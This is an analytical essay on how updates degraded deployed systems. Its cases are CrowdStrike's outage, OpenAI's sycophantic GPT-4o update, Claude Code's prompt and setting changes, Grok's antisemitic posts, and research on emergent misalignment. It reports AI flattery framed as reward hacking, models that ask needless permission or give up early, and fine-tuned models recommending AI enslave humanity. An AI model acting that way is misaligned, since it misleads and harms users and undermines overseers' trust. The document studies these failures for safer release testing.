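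On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two new sets of patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Its automatic checker, the Content Validator, approved them because it was written as if the sensor would supply 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed. iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* reports that the company had trusted the checker partly because similar releases had succeeded four times that year.

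The faulty file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. All of them had been online at some point during a 78-minute period. Airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare providers were still struggling with the effects days later. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online, which is within normal weekly variation.

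In its root-cause report, CrowdStrike still maintains that Rapid Response Content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". This describes the file accurately but is a poor guide to its risk, because the software that read the file ran in the kernel of millions of machines. CrowdStrike doesn't say that it ever rated the content as low-risk, but it released the content as though a bad file could do little damage. The sensor's matching rules do not learn from data, and an engineer could have found the mismatch in the number of fields by counting them.

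Like CrowdStrike's update, the Volvo experiments sent data from the cloud to a program that was already in place, so the kind of change can't explain the difference in outcome. Volvo limited its trial to 50 cars, and a car with a poor energy setting can still drive and return to its local values, whereas a Windows machine that has just crashed can't switch to a fallback. Ericsson's rule about settings would also have helped CrowdStrike, because no earlier file had used a specific value in the 21st field, so the new file fell outside the range that the company had tried.

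CrowdStrike's four earlier releases had succeeded without using the field that triggered the fault, so they provided almost no evidence about what would happen when a file used it. Even the staged release of the program in February had not exposed the mistake, because it was harmless until a file used that field.

The company has since corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and begun to test every new set of patterns. It now releases this content in stages, and customers can choose where and when to install it. A staged release would probably have limited the damage from the July fault, because the fault crashed machines quickly and visibly. If the first group had included one in every thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

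## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users. The update had gone through offline evaluations, safety tests, expert testing and an A/B test, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The fault was harder to notice than CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed computers, because a chatbot that flatters people keeps running and many of its users enjoy it.

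A model is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls that one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. The pharmacy team in the invented example had left a very similar failure off its list.

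### From rollout to rollback

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account that the company published on 29 April. Its longer account of 2 May gives the sequence:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended.
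- Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The system prompt had probably contributed to the fault. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after Sunday's fix. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference as a conversation went on. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the launch prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". However, a new prompt could have only a limited effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

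The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, in a post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI's release process had included no sycophancy test, so GG had not been thoroughly tested either.

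### How separate improvements added up to flattery

To build an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines the promising ones into a single model, and evaluates that model before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

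One change added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that each pass testing alone can still cause a failure when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old training process scores a frank answer 5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 2 points. The frank answer still leads by 3 points with any one change and by 1 point with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common. This happens even though the effects simply add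 up, and testing every pair of changes would not reveal it.

Only one combination of changes goes to users, and OpenAI evaluated that one. Testing every possible combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways. The fault arose from the combined effect of the changes and reached the public because of gaps in the checks.

OpenAI's explanation is still tentative. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. The company found cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores by exploiting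 the way its developers measure success.

### Why the checks passed

Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and the version that did best in the A/B tests was known internally as HH.

The offline evaluations included tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results looked good, including those on behaviour, but no test used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't yet brought that work into the release process.

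Sycophancy was a known kind of failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI could have written a test without predicting a new kind of failure. For example, it could have given the model a hundred bad plans, each presented once by a proud owner and once by a neutral observer, and checked whether the advice changed.

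The blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model could pass them by refusing every dangerous request and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, for frontier models and risky new products. The company was already giving some changes more scrutiny than others, though neither account says whether the April update was red teamed.

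The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI maintains that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, described HH as too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

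Which account is right matters for how a gate should work. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific failure it could have tested for within days, whereas if the official account is complete, the decision-makers had only a vague unease to weigh against good test results. In both accounts, they launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

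### An experiment that rewarded the fault

In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from HH, the new version, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees. Both results can come from flattery as well as helpfulness, so they were not necessarily good news.

Suppose one update in ten is too flattering, such an update wins its A/B test 80% of the time, and other updates win 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 updates, 80 flattering ones and 450 others would win. The chance that a winner is too flattering is 80 out of 530, or about 15%, up from 10% before the test. A larger experiment wouldn't fix this, because it would only measure users' preference for flattery more precisely.

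These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that people prefer flattering answers. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in Science in March 2026, of how 11 models responded to people's personal dilemmas. The models sided with the person 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right, so users like them would have no reason to press thumbs-down.

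OpenAI also used the A/B tests to choose among several candidates, which made the problem worse. If flattery raises the score, choosing the winner tends to select the more flattering version. Thumbs-up ratings had also served as both a reward in training and a measure in the experiment, so the experiment partly tested whether the model had learned what it was trained to do. The good result was therefore little evidence that the learned behavior was desirable.

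A live experiment can still work as a gate for sycophancy if someone measures sycophancy. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI took a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and estimated how many were sycophantic. The share was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o model. HH's test users had presumably received plenty of flattering answers, so a similar review of their conversations might have caught the fault without exposing anyone else.

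### How a scorer might have ranked the update

OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update. Earlier GPT-4o updates had also focused on personality and helpfulness, so this one would have looked routine. A team using the five-point scales from risk-based testing might have filled in its table as follows, though these scores are guesses and not OpenAI's.

| Failure | P score | I score | P × I |
|---|---|---|---|
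| A malicious user obtains dangerous instructions | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The model gets worse at coding | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The model flatters users too much | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With these scores, the team would have put most of its effort into malicious use and ability, and little into flattery. OpenAI's checks were also strongest in roughly those first two areas. In hindsight, flattery deserved a 5 for probability, since the failure happened, and perhaps a 4 for impact. That would have given it a score of 20 and ranked it first.

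None of the existing tests measured sycophancy, so their good results gave the team no reason to think it unlikely. But a scorer could easily have taken those results as reassurance and assigned it a low probability, especially since each training change had also looked good on its own.

The mistake about impact is more surprising, because impact is usually the easier of the two to estimate. This was harder for ChatGPT, because it has no fixed list of uses and a growing number of people relied on it for personal advice. Flattery is a nuisance when someone wants feedback on a poem, but a chatbot that agrees with everything may harm someone who is losing touch with reality.

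After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. The same share of 500 million would be 350,000 people. This gives some idea of how many people might be vulnerable to uncritical agreement, although OpenAI measured it months after the April update and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that users or their families had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026, but cautions that the reported links don't establish cause. HH was available to everyone for only about four days, so these cases can't simply be blamed on it.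 They are better evidence that an impact score of 2 would have been too low for sycophancy in general.

A higher risk value would have helped only if it led the team to run a new test, because HH would have passed the existing evaluations a second time. The testers' unease was a good reason to write one. Suppose their warning meant a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a week of targeted testing had an even chance of finding it. The delay would then prevent the harm 5% of the time, so it would be worthwhile if the harm was more than 20 times as bad as waiting a week. In its accounts, OpenAI mentions no urgent reason to release the update that Friday.

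However, a company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might rarely release anything. OpenAI describes one case in which the testers were right and gives no figures on how often similar worries proved unfounded. One case isn't enough to determine how much weight expert judgement deserves, but it does support letting experts request a specific test before launch, which is much less disruptive than letting them veto an update indefinitely.

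### Learning from real use

OpenAI also concludes that its evaluations "won't catch everything". It tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it already knows about, but it argues that real use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone, and learn which matter to people. The April release partly supports this, because two days of public use exposed a fault that the review process had let through.

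Public use revealed the problem more clearly than the A/B test did, although both used the same model. Users complained in their own words on social media, where they could compare examples and notice a pattern. Participants in an A/B test mostly leave ratings and usage data, and may not know they have a new version. OpenAI could have looked for the same kind of evidence earlier by asking its test users open questions or reading a sample of their conversations.

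Learning from real use also doesn't require releasing an update to everybody within two days. If OpenAI had held the rollout at one percent of ChatGPT's users for a week, it would have reached five million people, probably enough to produce complaints. Some of the harm would still have been hard to see, because a person whose delusions the chatbot encourages may be very satisfied with it.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

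OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour, try opt-in alpha tests, give interactive testing more weight, and add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Later system cards show that it did some of these things.

The clearest improvement came with GPT-5. On stored conversations designed to resemble real use, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in GPT-5's training. This works directly against the pressure from thumbs-up ratings, but if training and evaluation use the same scoring method, a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method recognises. The reduction in live traffic eases this concern only if OpenAI measured it in a sufficiently different way.

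In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced longer tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so that problems can develop over a conversation. OpenAI's cards for some later models also include an estimate of how often the model will misbehave on traffic that resembles real use.

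Sycophancy has become harder for outsiders to track. The GPT-5.3 card has no score for it, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but these cards don't show whether the improvement has lasted. Their sections on self-harm and emotional reliance rely on stored prompts, simulated users and online experiments, and cite no results from opt-in volunteers.

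These cards also show how OpenAI now handles conflicts between offline and live results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August models, broke OpenAI's rules, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

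As in April 2025, live results outweighed a warning. But this time the live measurement covered the harmful responses themselves, whereas the earlier one mostly recorded what users liked. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so 9.9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. However, the card doesn't give the size of the online experiment or the smallest increase it could have detected, so a reader can't tell whether the live result should have outweighed the offline one.

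Blocking evaluations now also cover other kinds of behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before employees could use it. This gate comes earlier than any OpenAI described for GPT-4o, though the company introduced it for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to watch user engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable use of return rates if the company also measures whether people return for the wrong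 reasons.

A further update on 29 October 2026 was meant to make GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, more concise and less flattering. OpenAI published release notes and a safety addendum for it, more than it published for the April 2025 update at launch. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor, released three weeks earlier, on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI gave no comparative results for flattery, so readers could not tell how far the update had reduced it.

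## Prompt and settings changes in Claude Code and Grok

OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o for its April 2025 update, but an AI product can also get worse without any change to its model's weights. Over about six weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic lowered a setting in Claude Code, introduced a bug in the code around the model and added a line to the system prompt. Users complained that the coding assistant had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic published a report that traced the complaints to these three changes.

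| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Answers that felt less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, quicker return to an idle session | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output | Worse code |

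### The lower reasoning effort

More reasoning effort usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up a customer's allowance sooner. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February, it set the default effort to high, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default and told users about the change in a dialog box.

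Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first responded by making the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. In early April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, still defended the new default, posting on Hacker News as bcherny that it was a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. One developer replied that they had learned of the change only when output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. If many users were unaware of the setting, the number who kept it is weak evidence of how many were happy with it. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days.

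Anthropic's tests had already measured the loss of intelligence, but the company misjudged how much it would matter to customers. In the risk formula, the probability was close to 1, and the error was in the estimate of impact. Cherny may have been right about most users, but a small average loss can be large for people with the hardest tasks, who are also the most likely to notice it.

### The lost reasoning

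Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits are available at each step. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of each recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, and deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. A user who comes back later has to pay for the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives Cherny's extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), where a single new message could use up a significant share of a customer's allowance. Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by clearing the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

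A bug made the code clear the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated clearing also stopped requests from matching the cached copy. Anthropic believes these cache misses, caused by a change meant to save tokens, are why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

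The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual pieces of code and of the whole product, and internal use. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public builds. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

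This was an ordinary bug, and conventional risk-based testing could have given the code a high priority because it sat where three complicated systems meet: Claude Code's handling of conversations, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. The correct result was also exactly defined, so an engineer could test for it by resuming an idle session, sending five messages and counting the remaining blocks of reasoning, as long as the display experiment was switched off.

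Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, which may have made such a test seem unimportant. But Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he read the report, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in sessions he has left idle than in new ones. One heavy user's habits don't show how common this is, though Anthropic could presumably find out from its usage records.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the newer Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. Anthropic already knew where the bug was and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, so this is weak evidence that the tool would have stopped the release.

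### The length limit and the ablation

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which uses more tokens. Before releasing it, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

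Anthropic found the damage through prompt ablation while it was investigating the complaints. It removed individual lines of the system prompt and compared test results with and without each line to measure that line's effect. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

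A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model completes 80% of coding tasks without the instruction and 77% with it. With 100 attempts under each prompt, chance alone would often produce a gap of 5 or 6 points in either direction. The team would need about 1,500 attempts under each prompt for a 3-point gap to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

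Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points. It also ran several evaluations, and with enough of them one will probably show a drop by chance. Both models got worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Nothing in the instruction concerns code quality, so the damage came from how the models had learned to respond to it. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, which was perhaps a clue. The text between tool calls may serve as working notes, which a word limit would cut short, but Anthropic doesn't explain the mechanism.

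Removing one line at a time can also miss combinations. According to Anthropic, the length limit caused harm together with other prompt changes. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the ablation may wrongly suggest that both are harmless. InfoQ reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the limit, and got better results by countering them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is one user's uncontrolled test of their own fix.

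### Why the causes were hard to separate

Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, erratic decline.

Between 26 March and 7 April, a customer could have been affected by the lower effort, the lost reasoning, or both. Someone who raised the effort and then resumed an idle session might still have got poor results and concluded that the setting made no difference. The caching bug remained for three days after Anthropic restored the high default. Anthropic then added the length limit on the same day that a new model was released, and many users would naturally have blamed the model for any further trouble.

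The faults were also hard to see in averages. Suppose users resume one session in ten after a long break, and the bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%, which could look like ordinary fluctuation. A team that looked at resumed sessions separately would see failures double.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, looked for the pattern in more than 6,800 stored sessions. Her main finding, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), was that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before an edit to editing with less context. Laurenzo also counted how often the model gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot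 be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026).

Cherny replied that a change to the interface had removed Claude's reasoning from stored sessions without reducing it, which probably distorted her analysis. This is a good objection to her estimates of how deeply the model reasoned, but a much weaker one to her evidence about what it read and edited. Some of the decline she found also began before 4 March, so Anthropic's three changes can't account for all of it. Cherny also says that on 9 February Anthropic began letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason. That change might have contributed, though he says the company evaluated it carefully and that it tends to work better than a fixed budget.

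Customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to save it. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied nothing was wrong, and that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. She also cites the head of a security firm whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%.

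### Tests for every prompt change

Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep ablating the prompt line by line. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and added guidance to CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. This restriction would have kept the length limit from affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

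Anthropic will put any change that could trade off against intelligence through a still broader evaluation suite, a gradual rollout and a soak period. In a soak period, a change runs for a set time before wider release so that slow or rare problems have time to appear. Anthropic hasn't said how long these periods will last.

Under the rule for prompts, every edit gets the tests, so nobody has to estimate a probability. The rule for soak periods works only if somebody recognises beforehand that a change might reduce intelligence. The effort change would clearly have qualified, but engineers could easily have treated the caching change as a harmless efficiency measure. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, so a team that assumed any such change might reduce intelligence would have sent all three through the slower process.

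A gradual rollout would also make causes easier to separate, because Anthropic could compare users with and without the change over the same days. It probably wouldn't reveal a 3% drop in coding quality unless Anthropic measured the quality of the code, because complaints from a small first group could easily get lost among the usual ones.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

A prompt change did much more harm at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. Its chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X and replies publicly when a user mentions it. xAI had already had trouble with Grok's prompt in May 2025. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that an unauthorised edit bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI promised stricter checks, public prompts and round-the-clock monitoring.

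Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok in its public system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, the company updated code that ran before the model received a post. xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025) blames this second change, which accidentally added an outdated set of instructions to the prompt. The Verge Today confirms that those instructions were separate from the weekend's edit.

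On Tuesday, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". eNCA's *xAI apologises for Grok's offensive posts* reports that Grok also suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. xAI's staff noticed bad responses that morning but didn't turn off the account's replies until 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. That day, the company also removed the line added over the weekend.

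xAI used ablations to find out which of the eleven old instructions had done the damage, and identified three:

- Speak bluntly, even if that offends politically correct people.
- Pick up on a post's tone, language and context, and answer in the same vein.
- Sound human and engaging, without repeating what the post has already said.

A careful reviewer would probably have questioned the first of these. The other two look like ordinary advice for running a social media account, but matching the tone of a thread full of hate speech means adding more of it, and xAI found that Grok did so. Another of the old instructions was to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. It looks at least as risky as the advice about tone, yet xAI doesn't list it among the causes. The replacement prompt even included an instruction to assume that the media are biased, according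 to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

xAI's explanation has gaps. It gives no figures from the ablations and doesn't mention the weekend's edit, so outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions would have had the same effect without it. An accident is also a more comfortable explanation for the company than a deliberate edit would be.

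xAI adds that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is true in the sense that the weights hadn't changed, but a model with different training might have refused to join in. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the posts, since developers first train such models on unfiltered online data.

xAI normally tests a new model by itself and then again as part of the Grok account, with the account's system prompt and a range of simulated X users. It doesn't say whether the Monday update went through these tests. If it did, they missed the problem; if it didn't, xAI had tested a different prompt from the one its users got.

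After the incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and tested it on simulations of the posts and threads that had provoked the worst replies. It also added monitoring and pre-release processes, but did not describe them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI published the new prompt as well. This lets outsiders criticise a deliberate edit, but it wouldn't expose instructions that a separate piece of code adds by mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that, on the day of the incident, the company said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. This measure is more robust because a filter can limit the harm whichever change caused it.

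The incident still affected Grok's answers after the bad instructions were gone. Willison noted on 15 July that Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the incident, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

### Size and type as guides to risk

All of these edits were small. Anthropic changed one default setting, introduced a bug in how often some code ran, and added about 20 words to a prompt. xAI's update added eleven short instructions, three of which mattered. As in Commey's prompt tests, the size of an edit did not predict its effect. The effects ranged from a 3% drop on one evaluation to Grok publicly praising Hitler.

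These cases don't show that small edits are as dangerous as large ones, because they became public when something went wrong, and nobody has published a count of the small edits that did no harm. An edit's size may still help predict the average probability of a failure, but small size is a poor reason to skip tests when a failure would be severe.

The type of an edit is more useful, mainly for choosing which test to run. A team can try each value of a setting and check code against an exact expected result, but to test a prompt it has to run the model on a large and varied set of tasks. The type can also be misleading. xAI's engineers updated ordinary code and ended up changing the prompt, so a gate that sorted changes by what the engineer had edited might have run only code tests on that update.

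It would be safer to compare the model's entire input before and after an update, and to require behavioural tests whenever the input differs unexpectedly. This would have exposed Grok's extra instructions. It would also have exposed the reasoning missing from Claude Code's input, if the test conversations had included a resumed session.

The impact of a change depended less on its size or type than on what happened to the output. Grok's replies went straight to the public, while a developer could usually inspect Claude's code before using it. In automated pipelines, however, a user quoted by InfoQ warns that a drop in Claude Code's quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". The same 20 words in a system prompt could therefore do more damage there than in a session that someone is watching.

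## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Neither Anthropic nor xAI had changed a model's weights in these incidents. Fine-tuning does change them, but the team can usually describe the change clearly because it knows which examples it used and what the model should learn from them. If the training set is 6,000 coding exercises, it seems reasonable to expect the model to write better or worse code and otherwise change little.

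Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning can have broad, harmful effects. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect became known as emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026.

### The insecure-code experiments

The training set paired 6,000 requests for help with Python code with replies containing security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a summary of the journal version, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others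 gave violent advice. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba Cloud, showed the effect too.

The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still far too high for a public chatbot.

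Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe:

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the reply contains | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

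The insecure and educational sets have identical replies, so a reviewer who read only the replies couldn't tell which set was dangerous. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teacher's request in the educational set gives an innocent reason for the bad code, and that without it the replies are consistent with an assistant that has malicious intentions.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers caused none. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment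 than absurd ones, and they are harder to catch when people screen training data by eye.

Later studies found large effects in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, including the models that had scored much better beforehand. A good score for the current version is therefore weak evidence that the next fine-tuned version will be safe.

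### Side effects of harmless data

All of those training sets contained bad examples, but harmless data can also make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users don't intend it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work among several studies in which ordinary examples from standard instruction datasets weakened safety training. One proposed explanation is that safety training affects only a small part of a model, so later training of almost any kind can disturb that part.

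More recent studies also found that harmless fine-tuning can make models less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which it raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a loss of safety in models that process sound. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment after five to ten training steps on harmless human-written text, though the models had also become slightly incoherent.

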